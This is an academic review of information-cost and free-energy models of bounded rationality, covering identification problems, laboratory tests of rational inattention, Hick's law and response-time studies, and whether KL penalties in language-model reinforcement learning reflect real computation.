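Take any policy P that gives every action a positive probability, and any utilities U, however implausible. Choose any positive α and set the prior to

Q(x) = P(x) exp(−αU(x)) / Σ P(y) exp(−αU(y))

The choice rule multiplies Q(x) by exp(αU(x)), which cancels the exponential in its numerator and leaves P(x) times a constant. Normalizing this gives P, so P maximizes free energy for those utilities.

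A researcher can also fix the prior first. For any Q that gives every action a positive probability, and any constant c, the same policy is optimal if the utilities are

U(x) = (1/α) log( P(x)/Q(x) ) + c

The agent in the earlier example takes one of four actions with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 1/12. So far, its most frequent action was worth 1, the others were worth 0, and its prior was uniform. If the most frequent action is instead worth 0 and the others are worth 1, the model still fits perfectly with exp(α) = 9 and a prior that gives the most frequent action a probability of 0.964 and each other action 0.012. On this account, the agent has a very strong bad habit that deliberation only partly overcomes. The model also fits the same behavior if the agent is indifferent among all four actions and follows its prior.

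For the same choices, the policy's divergence from the prior is 0.549 nats if the agent likes the option it chooses most often, 0.298 nats if it dislikes that option, and zero if it is indifferent. Choices alone therefore don't determine the information cost. A researcher who wants to compare that cost with seconds or joules needs other evidence about the prior.

Choices don't determine α either, because α and the utilities enter the choice rule only as the product αU. If a researcher doubles every utility and halves α, the policy stays the same. An agent with a low information cost therefore behaves exactly like one with a high information cost that cares proportionally more about the outcome. A researcher who reports that one person has a higher α than another is assuming that both value the rewards equally.

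Mutual information gives the researcher less freedom, since the prior has to equal the agent's average behavior. But the researcher can still fit nearly any behavior by choosing the utilities. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2022) proves that, for any policy with a finite information cost, there is a policy arbitrarily close to it that is optimal for some utilities. The result holds for mutual information and a very broad class of other costs. Under further conditions, including that learning more always raises the information cost, the nearby policy is the only optimal one, so the result doesn't depend on the agent being indifferent. Someone who knew an agent's information cost exactly, but knew nothing about its utilities, could therefore rule out almost none of the ways it might choose from a single menu.

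### The same problem in other theories

Quantal response equilibrium is a theory of games in which each player adds a random error to the payoff of every action and picks the action with the highest total. Each player also correctly anticipates how often the others will take each action. In its usual form, the theory gives the exponential choice rule with a uniform prior. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that a researcher who can choose the error distribution can fit any behavior in any finite game, as long as every action has a positive probability.

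Their result holds even though the errors for each action must average zero. A nonuniform prior is a cruder way to fit the data, because it has the same effect as adding a fixed bonus of (1/α) log Q(x) to each action's utility. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show how to fit the data without the bonus. Suppose one option pays 1, another pays 2, and the researcher wants the player to choose the worse one 90 percent of the time. The better option has no error. The worse option's error is 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. Nine times in ten, the worse option's total is therefore 3, and the player picks it over the option that pays 2.

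In 2020, Mogens Fosgerau and colleagues proved that, for a fixed set of options, any model in which people add random errors to utilities gives the same choice probabilities as some model of rational inattention, provided the researcher can replace mutual information with a suitable cost. Researchers therefore can't tell from a good fit to choices from one set of options whether people face a cost of information or just have variable tastes.

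In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows an agent's entire policy but neither its goals nor how it reasons. The same policy could come from an agent that pursues a goal perfectly or from one that perfectly fails to achieve the opposite goal. They prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, because false explanations like these can be about as simple as the true one. The exponential choice rule has the same ambiguity. With a uniform prior, reversing the agent's preferences and changing α from 2.197 to −2.197 still has it take the same action 75 percent of the time.

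Ortega and colleagues concede in a footnote that for any policy "one can always engineer a variational principle that is extremized by it", meaning an objective that the policy maximizes or minimizes. This applies to every claim that behavior is optimal, including those of standard decision theory. A standard theorist can explain any fixed habit by giving a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Information costs let a theorist explain random behavior in the same way. The objection is therefore a reason to discount a good fit in a single task, whichever theory achieves it.

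### Changing the incentives and nothing else

The model makes predictions once a researcher holds some of its inputs fixed and changes others. Suppose the researcher sets the four-action agent's utilities by paying it, then either adds a bonus of 1 for its favorite action or doubles every payment, while the prior and α stay the same.

| Explanation of the original 75 percent | Prior probability of the favorite | Favorite's probability after the bonus | Favorite's probability after doubling |
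|---|---|---|---|
| The agent likes its favorite | 0.25 | 96% | 96% |
| The agent is indifferent | 0.75 | 96% | 75% |
| The agent dislikes its favorite | 0.964 | 96% | 25% |

The bonus tests the model, because the odds of the favorite against each other action must rise exactly ninefold. Of the two changes, only doubling the payments separates the three explanations. A researcher who refits α after each change can't use the doubling to separate them. If the agent still chose its favorite 75 percent of the time after its payments doubled, the researcher could halve α and still maintain that the agent liked its favorite.

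According to Haile and colleagues, studies of quantal response equilibrium typically estimate the corresponding parameter separately for each treatment. A single distribution of errors explained how behavior changed with payoffs in the traveler's dilemma, but a formal test on other data rejected a fixed distribution.

Researchers can also test an assumed information cost by changing the menu, even if they don't know the utilities. Lipnowski and Ravid show that for many smooth information costs, an agent's choices from one menu often determine its choices from every smaller menu. Suppose there are three equally likely states, each with a different right action, and a person takes the right action 80 percent of the time and each wrong one 10 percent. If the information cost is mutual information, the 8-to-1 odds determine how much better the right action is, in units of 1/α. If the experimenter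 then removes the third action, the person should take the right action 8/9 of the time (about 89 percent) in the first and second states, and each remaining action half the time in the third. Any other result contradicts the assumed information cost.

Goeree and colleagues instead restrict the choice rule. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, every action has a positive probability, and these probabilities change smoothly with payoffs. An action becomes more likely when its payoff rises, and actions with higher payoffs are more likely than those with lower payoffs.

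These conditions can rule out many behaviors. In one example, a row player chooses "up" or "down" and a column player chooses "left" or "right". The row player wins 9 for up and left, wins 1 for down and right, and otherwise loses 1. The column player loses 1 whenever the row player wins and gains 1 otherwise. Only a sixth of all combinations of choice probabilities meet the conditions. The conditions also imply that the row player will choose "up" more often if the prize of 9 is raised. People do this in experiments, but Nash equilibrium predicts no change in the row player's behavior.

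The agent that most often chooses an action it dislikes violates the condition that better actions are more likely. An information-bounded agent with a uniform prior satisfies all four conditions, but one whose prior represents strong habits may violate that one. A good fit in this game also wouldn't favor the exponential form over other smooth rules. Goeree and colleagues show that if each player can have a separate error rate, the exponential rule can produce every combination the conditions allow, and so can other smooth rules.

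### Tests that leave the cost function open

In 2015, Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean derived two conditions that choices must satisfy if people weigh the benefit of learning against some cost, without specifying the cost. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) applies these conditions to laboratory experiments. To check them, the researcher has to know the person's utilities and record how often the person takes each action in each state.

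The "no improving action switches" condition requires people to use their information well. Each action a person takes must be the best one given how likely each state is when they take it. Someone who usually bets on red when most of the balls are blue violates this condition, because they would earn more by reversing their bets.

"No improving attention cycles" concerns how people choose what to learn. Let G₁(π₂) be the expected payoff in problem 1 from using the information π₂ that the person gathers in problem 2, and let K be the cost of information. If the person learns optimally in both problems, then

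G₁(π₁) − K(π₁) ≥ G₁(π₂) − K(π₂)

G₂(π₂) − K(π₂) ≥ G₂(π₁) − K(π₁)

Adding the two lines cancels the costs and leaves

G₁(π₁) + G₂(π₂) ≥ G₁(π₂) + G₂(π₁)

So the person can't earn more in total by swapping the information between the problems. If the problems differ only in the reward for a right answer, accuracy can't fall as the reward rises.

Choices are consistent with some cost function if and only if they meet both conditions. The cancellation requires K to stay the same across problems, but it works whether K is measured in nats, seconds or calories. Choices that meet both conditions therefore don't particularly support information costs.

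Denti provides a test for the narrower class of costs that equal the expected reduction in some measure of uncertainty, such as entropy. A cost in this class is a sum over the beliefs a person might end up with, weighted by how often they reach each one. We can therefore imagine the person trading individual beliefs between two problems, not just swapping all the information. The total cost stays the same if each belief is as common overall as before and the beliefs in each problem still average to that problem's starting belief. If such a trade would raise the person's total payoff, their cost isn't in this class. Denti also shows how to estimate the cost from choices without assuming a formula.

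### What people did in the laboratory

Dean and Neligh ran four experiments with students at New York University and Columbia University. Each screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and the best action depended on how many were red. The students knew how likely each number of red balls was, and they faced each problem 50 to 75 times without a time limit. Where the size of the reward mattered, the students earned points that raised their chance of winning a cash prize, because expected utility is proportional to that chance even if utility isn't proportional to money.

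The experiment on menus had 28 participants and screens with either 49 or 51 red balls. A safe option always paid 50 points. A risky one paid 30 or 40 points if there were 49 red balls and 52 or 55 if there were 51, depending on the group. With so little to gain, many people took the safe option without looking closely. Dean and Neligh then added an option that paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This gave people a reason to look, and when they found 51 red balls, the first risky option paid the most. Its share of choices on screens with 51 red balls rose from 28.3 to 55.6 percent.

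In a model where people have random tastes but fixed attention, adding an option can't make an old one more popular. The same is true of an information-bounded agent with one fixed prior over actions, because each new option adds a term to the normalizing sum Z and so lowers the probability of all the others. An agent penalized for mutual information can produce the observed increase because its prior adapts to the menu. Fixing the prior makes the model testable, and the fixed-prior model failed in this experiment.

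A second group of 52 people earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points for correctly judging whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. Average accuracy rose from 67 percent at the lowest reward to 75 percent at the highest, and 81 percent of the participants showed no significant violation of either of Caplin and Dean's conditions. The increase also counts against the theory that a fixed capacity is the only limit on how much information people process, which predicts the same accuracy at every reward.

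If mutual information is the cost, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer must be proportional to the reward, which predicts a far steeper increase in accuracy. The average accuracy at 5 points implies a cost of about 7 points per nat. At that rate, people would make about one error in 700,000 choices for 95 points, but they made one in four. The average at 95 points implies about 86 points per nat, which predicts only 51 percent accuracy at 5 points. A researcher who refitted α for each reward would match all the averages and not notice the twelvefold difference between the implied costs.

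These calculations use group averages, which can exaggerate the model's failure because people differ in how hard they find attention. But Dean and Neligh found the same pattern within individuals. In 221 comparisons between two reward levels for the same person, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than predicted in 66 and significantly faster in only 8.

The third experiment, with 54 people, tested costs that measure the expected reduction in some kind of uncertainty. The screen showed either 47 or 53 red balls, and a right answer paid $10. The initial probability of 47 red balls ranged from 50 to 85 percent. Suppose a person who starts at 50 percent looks until they are 80 percent sure of either answer. Under these costs, they should also stop at those two beliefs when they start at 60 or 75 percent. If they start at 85 percent, they should answer "47" without looking.

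At a given starting probability, 27 to 35 percent of the people who should have stopped looking, according to the theory, always gave the likelier answer, compared with 0 to 13 percent of those who should have kept looking. The theory therefore predicted who was more likely to stop, but most of the people it predicted would stop did not. Those who should have kept looking mostly stopped at the same beliefs as before, though one of six comparisons showed a significant difference.

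The last experiment tested mutual information's prediction that accuracy doesn't depend on how far the number of red balls is from 50. Among 23 people, accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball away from 50. An earlier version of the paper, Dean and Neligh (2017), also had a task in which 24 people looked for the most common letter in a grid. Their reward depended on which side of a cutoff in the alphabet that letter fell. The letters on either side of the cutoff don't look especially alike, and the prediction of equal accuracy was roughly right in this task.

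### Repairing the cost function

Dean and Neligh then fitted other cost functions and compared them using the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and is lower for better models. On the data from varying rewards, the mutual information cost scored 372. Raising mutual information to a fitted power lowered the score to 41, and replacing Shannon entropy with a more general measure of uncertainty lowered it to 42. On the data on distance from 50, Hébert and Woodford's neighborhood-based costs, which make neighboring states harder to tell apart, improved the score most, from 479 to 313.

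These improvements far outweigh the penalty for the extra parameters, but the fitted values vary between experiments. The best-fitting exponent was 4.23 in the experiment that varied rewards, 0.94 in the one that varied distance from 50, and 2.98 for the combined data. The distance experiment always paid $10, so it provided little evidence about how people respond to rewards. Even so, a researcher who wants to use a power law elsewhere has no established exponent to use.

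People may also misjudge their own costs of attention. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) varied the reward for accuracy and asked people how much they would pay to make a task easier. People offered more when the reward was higher, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had understood their own costs correctly. Experience and feedback didn't necessarily remove the bias. If people do misjudge their costs, a cost function fitted to their choices combines the real cost of attention with their mistakes about it.

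### Do algorithmic models do better?

Theories about programs also leave some choices to the modeler. Halpern and Pass's framework does not fix the costs of computation, and Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality does not fix the machine. If the machine can run only one program, that program is optimal regardless of its behavior. Camara's restrictions hold for any reasonable machine, but they concern menus of unlimited size, and a large enough lookup table could reproduce any finite set of recorded choices.

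A researcher who specifies a machine and a method gets predictions. In Morris and Strack's model, for example, an agent watches a noisy signal, and each second reduces its payoff by a fixed amount. If the agent is right 67 percent of the time when a correct answer earns 5 points, it should be right about 98 percent of the time when it earns 95. The observed figure is 75 percent, so this prediction is much too high, though it is closer than the near-perfect accuracy that mutual information predicts. Measuring cost in seconds instead of nats therefore doesn't explain why people respond so weakly to rewards.

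A program that counts every ball takes the same work whatever the reward, so someone who uses it should guess when the reward is low and be almost always right once it is high enough. Dean and Neligh saw a few people count the balls precisely. For 29 percent of participants in the experiment on rewards, the best-fitting model was one in which the person never looks. A mixture of guessers, glancers and counters could produce a gradual rise in average accuracy as the reward increases. But a researcher who assigns each person a program after seeing their answers has as much freedom as one who picks a prior.

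The advantage of an algorithmic model is that a researcher can often measure its costs separately from the choices it has to explain. In online chess, for example, a clock records the time each move takes. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) used millions of moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer about a move with the cost of having less time for later ones. Highly skilled players balanced the two, while less skilled players spent too long on their moves. Because Howard measured the cost using clock times, it couldn't be adjusted to make the less skilled players look optimal.

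## Whether information predicts human response time and effort

Psychologists have timed simple decisions since the 1950s, and some found that response time rises linearly with the number of bits in the choice. If each bit took the same time in every task, information cost would be proportional to thinking time, at least in people.

### Hick's law

In 1952, the psychologist William Hick timed people as they pressed the key that belonged to whichever of several lamps had lit up. Each doubling of the number of lamps added roughly the same delay. With N equally likely lamps, a correct press carries log₂ N bits, and the usual form of Hick's law is

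T = T₀ + b log₂ N

where T₀ is the time needed to see the lamp and move a finger, and b is the extra time per bit. Ray Hyman soon found that response time also depends on how likely each signal is. That finding supports an explanation based on information over one based on the number of lamps alone.

The extra time per bit varies a lot between tasks.

| Task | Extra time per bit |
|---|---|
| Press the button that lights up | 31 ms |
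| Press the button opposite the one that lights up | 68 ms |
| Press the learned key for an image, under a deadline | 273 ms |

The two button tasks come from a pilot experiment with six people in *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing*. The image task comes from *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, which tested 75 people and measured policy complexity in bits. The figure for the image task may be too high or too low as a measure of decision time, because the experimenters imposed deadlines of 2, 1 and 0.5 seconds, which could have changed both how long people took and the policies they used.

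In some tasks, b is close to zero. In 1959, J. A. Leonard had people press down with whichever finger felt a vibration, and they were about as fast with eight possible fingers as with two. The same year, G. H. Mowbray and M. V. Rhoades reported that after tens of thousands of trials, a volunteer responded as quickly with four options as with two. *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name codes* (Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues, 2005) describes similar results for eye movements, where people start looking at a target just as quickly however many targets are possible. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* notes that the effect becomes undetectable when the pairing of signals and responses is very simple or very well practiced.

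Practice doesn't always remove the effect of set size on response time. *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* (van 't Wout, 2017) cites two studies that still found sizable effects after 5,000 and 15,000 trials. But even a large reduction in the effect is a problem for the idea that each bit takes a fixed amount of time, because practice doesn't reduce the number of bits in a correct response. It usually makes people more accurate, which raises their policy complexity.

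### A changed prior or a changed mechanism?

A defender of information costs can say that practice and natural pairings change a person's prior over responses. Suppose this prior gives probability 0.9 to whichever button lights up and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the others. Always pressing the lit button then diverges from the prior by only 0.15 bits, however many buttons there are. Always pressing the opposite button diverges by 4.9 bits with four buttons and 6.1 bits with eight. If time follows divergence, the number of buttons should affect response time only under the opposite-button rule. Eye movements fit this pattern well. In an experiment that van 't Wout cites, the number of targets had an effect only when people had to look away from the target, not when they looked toward it.

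This explanation needs a default that depends on which button is lit, but mutual information uses one default for every state. With eight equally likely buttons, perfect performance has a policy complexity of 3 bits under either rule. The defender therefore has to give up policy complexity as the measure and find another way to establish the default. Inferring it from response times would be circular. A researcher could rush people and see whether their mistakes are mostly presses of the lit button.

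Van 't Wout's own experiment varied the number of alternatives while keeping the frequency of some responses fixed. Twenty-four people learned which keys to press for colors and shapes, with four keys in one half of the session and six in the other. Two of the stimuli each made up a quarter of the trials in both halves, so a correct response to either one always carried 2 bits. The gaps between their appearances were also equally long in both halves. The other stimuli each appeared less often in the six-key half.

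| Stimuli | Bits with four keys | Bits with six keys | Extra time with six keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two matched stimuli | 2 | 2 | 52 ms |
| The others | 2 | 3 | 150 ms |

If the prior is how often a person presses each key, the matched stimuli should take no extra time. Keeping their frequency constant removed about two thirds of the delay, which suggests that frequency matters a great deal. The remaining 52 ms needs another explanation, such as competition between memories of different pairings. This remaining delay is also less certain, because it shrank from 99 ms in the first third of the trials to 27 ms in the last, and was no longer statistically significant when van 't Wout excluded the first third.

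Practice could also change the procedure a person uses. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, model an animal with a slow system that works out the consequences of actions and a fast one that stores the values of past actions. The animal deliberates about an action only if

VPI(a) > R̄τ

Here VPI(a) is the expected gain from knowing the exact value of action a, R̄ is the average reward per second, and τ is the time needed to evaluate one action. As the stored values become more reliable, the expected gain from deliberating falls, and the animal responds from habit. Rats in a maze behave roughly this way. Early in training they pause at a junction and look from one path to the other, but they do this much less once they know the maze well.

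In this model, an animal can take the same actions before and after the switch, so its policy complexity stays the same while its decision time falls. Deliberation time is also proportional to the number of actions the animal evaluates, not to its logarithm. The model shows that a change of mechanism can explain faster responses, but response times alone don't establish that this happens in people.

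The logarithm in Hick's law doesn't require the brain to process bits either. Usher, Olami and McClelland analyze a model in which noisy evidence accumulates for each possible response, and the first response to reach a threshold is chosen. With more possible responses, a wrong one is more likely to reach the threshold first by chance. Keeping accuracy constant therefore requires raising the threshold roughly with the logarithm of the number of responses, and the time needed to reach it rises in the same way. A researcher could predict this agent's response times from bits even though it never encodes anything in bits.

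### Response time and policy complexity

According to *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, the psychologist Donald Laming noted that people in Hick's experiments responded to one signal at a time, so they couldn't use the coding that Shannon's theorem relies on. Fox sees the same problem in controllers. Policy compression assumes instead that the brain reads a codeword for each signal at a constant rate, and that assumption needs evidence from response times.

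In Lai and Gershman's key-pressing experiments, people with more complex policies took longer to respond. The correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.67 across six conditions, so policy complexity accounted for 26 to 45 percent of the variation in response time between people. Two rival models without a penalty on complexity predicted a negative correlation. But these correlations compare different people, and some of the relationship could come from differences in how carefully people did the task. For example, someone who presses keys without looking at the image is fast and has a policy complexity near zero.

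Comparisons within the same people give less consistent results. When Lai and Gershman cut the time limit from 2 seconds to 1, policy complexity fell by 0.50 standard deviations and response time by 0.88. This shows that people simplify their policies when they have to hurry, but the simpler policies may not have made them faster, since the deadline itself forced faster responses.

In another task, they showed one image three times as often as each of the others. Policy complexity didn't change detectably, but people responded faster than when all the images were equally common, by 0.36 standard deviations. They also had more practice in that condition, with 150 trials instead of 90. In some conditions, policy complexity rose during learning while response times fell. Lai and Gershman therefore predicted the time of each response from two quantities:

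log(P(a|s)/P(a)) and −Σ P(a|s) log P(a|s)

The left-hand quantity, the information cost, measures how much more likely the chosen action is in this state than overall. The other quantity is the entropy of the person's choice probabilities in this state, which falls as the person becomes surer of the right key. Both coefficients are fitted to the data. The model can therefore predict that a person gets faster as their policy becomes more complex, but only because it includes entropy as well as information cost.

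Lai and Gershman distinguish policy complexity from computational complexity, which is the number of operations an algorithm performs. They note that planning ahead takes more operations than using stored values but doesn't necessarily require a more complex policy.

In *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) varied the incentive to be fast without imposing a deadline. In one experiment, 198 people pressed keys in response to four images, with a gap of 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds between trials. Each test block lasted three minutes, so shorter gaps favored simpler, faster policies.

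A simplified version of the task shows how large the advantage can be. Four images appear equally often, and each has its own correct key. The correct key pays 1 with probability 0.75, and any other key pays 1 with probability 0.25. A response takes 0.3 seconds plus 0.3 seconds per bit, and feedback takes another 0.3 seconds.

| How often the person presses the right key | Policy complexity | Reward per second, no gap | Reward per second, 2-second gap |
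|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 bits | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 0.79 bits | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 2 bits | 0.63 | 0.23 |

A person who is right three times in four earns more per second than one who is always right when there is no gap, but slightly less when the gap is 2 seconds. As this reasoning predicts, people used more complex policies and responded more slowly when the gaps were longer.

In a second experiment, 99 people saw two, four or six images, and both complexity and response time rose with the number of images. Liu, Lai and colleagues also fitted a race model to these data. It reproduced the rise in complexity but not the rise in response time. This doesn't rule out every race model, because the rising threshold in Usher and colleagues' model does produce this increase in response time.

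### Does mental effort rise in proportion to bits?

Response time and effort could follow different curves. Liu and colleagues examined this in 2025 by combining two earlier experiments with two new ones.

| What varied | Participants analyzed |
|---|---|
| Gap between trials: 0, 0.5 or 2 seconds | 97 |
| Number of images: 2, 4 or 6 | 99 |
| Number of images: 2, 6 or 7 | 153 |
| Larger reward for a right answer: 0.025 or 2.5 cents | 119 |

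Policy complexity rose with longer gaps, more images and larger rewards, as they had predicted in advance. But people used simpler policies than they should have if time were their only cost. Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to a mental cost and compared three formulas for it: zero, a constant amount per bit, and

θ₁I + θ₂I²

where I is policy complexity and θ₁ and θ₂ are fitted numbers. Doubling I doubles the θ₁ term but quadruples the θ₂ term.

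Each formula's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to data left out of the fit, so higher scores are better. Adding a constant cost per bit raised the total score by 244 to 606 points, depending on the experiment. Adding the squared term raised it by a further 28, 37, 34 and 127 points. The evidence that people avoid complex policies is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular cost curve.

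The largest gain from the squared term came from the experiment on rewards, which needed an extra assumption. People could earn less than one cent in total from being accurate in the low-reward block, so the model predicted that they wouldn't look at the images. They did look, and Liu and colleagues accounted for this by setting the value of a right answer in that block to 75 percent of its value in the high-reward block. They chose this figure and planned the comparison of cost formulas after seeing the data.

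Liu and colleagues inferred effort, rather than measuring it directly, from the gap between people's policies and the policies that would have earned the most. They assumed that people had found the best policy for their chosen level of complexity. But imperfect learning could also produce simple policies, since someone who has forgotten which key goes with an image can't fully use the image to choose a key.

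If the squared term is real, however, it is evidence against a single exchange rate, because each extra bit would have added more effort than the one before. Average response time in the same experiments rose linearly with policy complexity, so each extra bit added the same amount of time. No single value of α could then represent both costs.

### A reaction-time model built on KL divergence

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to sequences of decisions. Their simulated agent learns to cross a grid while avoiding holes or a cliff. It keeps a running record of how often it makes each move, and it loses reward whenever a move is more likely in its present position than overall. They define its reaction time in position s as

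RT(s) = RT₀ + m D(P(·|s)‖P(·))

where P(·|s) gives its move probabilities in that position, P(·) gives its overall move frequencies, and RT₀ and m are constants.

In simulations on two grids, the agent was slowest near the goal, the holes and the cliff, where mistakes had the worst consequences. A higher penalty per nat made its policy simpler and its reaction times shorter. The shorter times follow from how RT(s) is defined, since lowering the divergence lowers RT(s). Wu and Sims present the model as a framework. They don't fit it to human data, and they leave tests on human reaction times for later.

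The constants are also arbitrary, with RT₀ set to 0.001 and m to 1. If the agent makes its four moves equally often overall, a position that calls for one particular move has a divergence of 1.386 nats, so the agent's reaction time there is about 1,400 times the baseline, RT₀. In the pilot experiment where people pressed a lit button, choosing among four buttons would take only about 1.2 times as long as responding with no choice.

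The formula has problems that better constants wouldn't solve. It has no term for uncertainty about the right action, which Lai and Gershman needed to explain why people became faster as they learned. It also predicts no delay for van 't Wout's matched stimuli, because an accurate response to them has the same divergence with four keys as with six.

In the simulation, computing time also hardly varies with divergence. In every position, the program looks up four stored values, converts them into probabilities and draws a move. This takes essentially the same number of operations beside the cliff as far away from it, so the reaction times that Wu and Sims calculate are not their agent's running times.

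### Hard problems with short answers

In all these experiments, people only had to learn and recall which response went with each signal, or could answer without any calculation. In 2022, Juan Pablo Franco and colleagues instead gave people three kinds of problems to solve, including the knapsack problem, which asks whether some selection from a set of items reaches a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Such problems tend to be hardest when the limits are tight enough that few selections, if any, work, but not so tight that clearly none does. Franco and colleagues calculated each problem's hardness from its mathematical structure, and this predicted how long people spent on it and how often they got it right.

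They didn't test an information cost on these data, but the results would be hard to explain with mutual information. If "yes" and "no" are equally often correct and people are right 90 percent of the time on easy problems and 70 percent on hard ones, their answers carry 0.53 bits of information about the correct answer on easy problems and 0.12 on hard ones. Policy complexity would then be lower when people thought longer, the opposite of what Lai and Gershman found.

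Carlos Correa and colleagues (2023) studied how people break a journey into stages. Their theory assumes that people choose intermediate goals to reduce the work of planning, measured by how long a search algorithm takes to find a route, while keeping the route short. They asked 806 people about routes through 30 networks. The intermediate goals people chose fitted this theory better than two rival theories, although a simple rule of thumb that favors points on many of the shortest routes fitted best. The theory helps explain why this rule works.

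One of the rival models is close to an information account because it selects the stages that most efficiently describe good routes. But it doesn't use policy complexity or KL divergence from a prior over actions, so the result doesn't test those measures directly. The study also examined which goals people chose, not how long they took to plan, so it supports computational cost as a predictor of behavior, whereas Franco and colleagues' results connect computational cost with time.

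### Equal bits, unequal computation

None of these studies gives the same people two tasks that match in bits but differ by a known amount of computation. The opposite-button pilot comes closest, because each rule carried the same number of bits. But finding the opposite button takes little calculation, and people may be slow at it because they have to resist a habit.

A better experiment would show a new row of five random digits from 1 to 8 on each trial, so nobody could memorize the answers. Under one rule, people would add the digits, divide by four and press one of four keys to report the remainder. Under the other, they would first multiply the digits by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, in order. All four answers are equally likely under both rules, so perfect performance carries 2 bits under each. Both rules require people to read every digit. The experimenter would have to check for shortcuts, such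 as multiplying by 3 instead of 7, which leaves the same remainder.

The experimenter could also vary the number of bits while keeping the arithmetic the same, by choosing rows so that one key is right 70 percent of the time. Perfect performance would then carry 1.36 bits. In van 't Wout's six-key task, people responded 96 ms faster to stimuli that were twice as common, a difference of one bit. At that rate, making the answers more predictable would shorten responses by about 60 ms, on a calculation that takes several seconds.

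Almost everyone would expect the multiplication rule to take longer, so the accuracy people choose would be more informative than their response time. Suppose they can spend as long as they like on each row and earn the same amount for a right answer under either rule. With the same prior and a fixed α, the free-energy formula predicts equal accuracy under both rules. If people guess more often when they have to multiply, a researcher would need a different α for each rule, even though the bits and the rewards are identical.

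## Whether KL penalties and entropy bonuses in AI training stand for real limits

We can check directly whether the free-energy formula's information cost tracks the computation a language model performs. An engineer can count the model's operations for every token, whereas nobody can count the steps a person's brain takes to choose a key. Many methods for training these models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which rewards shape a program's policy, also use the formula almost unchanged.

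### The two objectives

Engineers usually start from a reference model that has learned to predict text. They train a copy of it to earn a higher reward, which may come from a model of people's preferences or from a program that checks answers. They also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the copy moves away from the reference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as

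J(P) = E[r(x)] − β D(P‖Q)

Here x is a whole response, r(x) is its reward, P is the trained model and Q is the reference model. This objective is the free energy, with the reward as the utility, the reference model as the prior, and β in place of 1/α, so the optimal policy is also the same, with P(x) proportional to Q(x) exp(r(x)/β).

In robotics and games there is often no reference model, and engineers add a bonus for randomness instead:

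J(P) = E[r(x)] + β H(P), where H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

H(P) is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. With N actions, it equals log N minus the policy's KL divergence from a uniform prior. The entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty with a uniform prior, plus a constant. In the four-action problem, the policy that is right 75 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.837 nats. With β at 0.455, it scores 1.13 with the entropy bonus and has a free energy of 0.50. The difference of 0.63 is the same for every policy, so the same policy maximizes both.

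### The arithmetic behind each token

A standard language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with 7 billion weights performs about 14 billion. Attention to the earlier text adds more operations as the text gets longer. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the resulting probabilities, because the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary whether the result is near certainty or an even spread.

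The trained model has as many weights as the reference model, so it does the same amount of arithmetic per token whether its KL divergence from the reference is zero or 20 nats. Some networks can skip layers on easy tokens, but KL divergence would measure the computation they avoid only if the amount of skipping varied with the divergence.

The penalty even adds work during training, because the program has to run the reference model over every sampled response to calculate it.

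### Longer responses at little divergence

A model that reasons at length before answering performs far more computation than one that answers at once, mainly because it writes more tokens. The KL penalty doesn't measure the number of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves that the KL divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. If every token follows the reference model's probabilities, that sum is zero whether the response has ten tokens or 10,000.

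GRPO, a popular training method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), further weakens the link between the KL penalty and response length because it averages the penalty over the tokens in each response. Suppose two responses both diverge by 0.01 nats per token, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other has 10,000. GRPO penalizes them equally, even though the longer one diverges by 100 nats in total instead of 10 and takes at least ten times as much arithmetic to generate.

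Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, show how much a small KL divergence can change computation. They forced a base model, Olmo-3-7B, to open every response with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose from 42 to 78 percent, and its average response grew from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens. Unforced, the model chooses this opening with a probability of 0.14. If that probability is the same for every problem, forcing the opening and changing nothing else produces a KL divergence from the base model of −log 0.14, or 1.97 nats. The extra 1,900 tokens take about 27 trillion operations.

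Longer responses weren't always more accurate. Some other openings produced about twice as many tokens as this one but scored lower than using no forced opening.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of the training data. The probability of "Okay" at this point in a response fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, but forcing the word still elicited reasoning. The divergence needed to force it therefore rose from 1.9 to 14.5 nats, even though the network does the same arithmetic per token.

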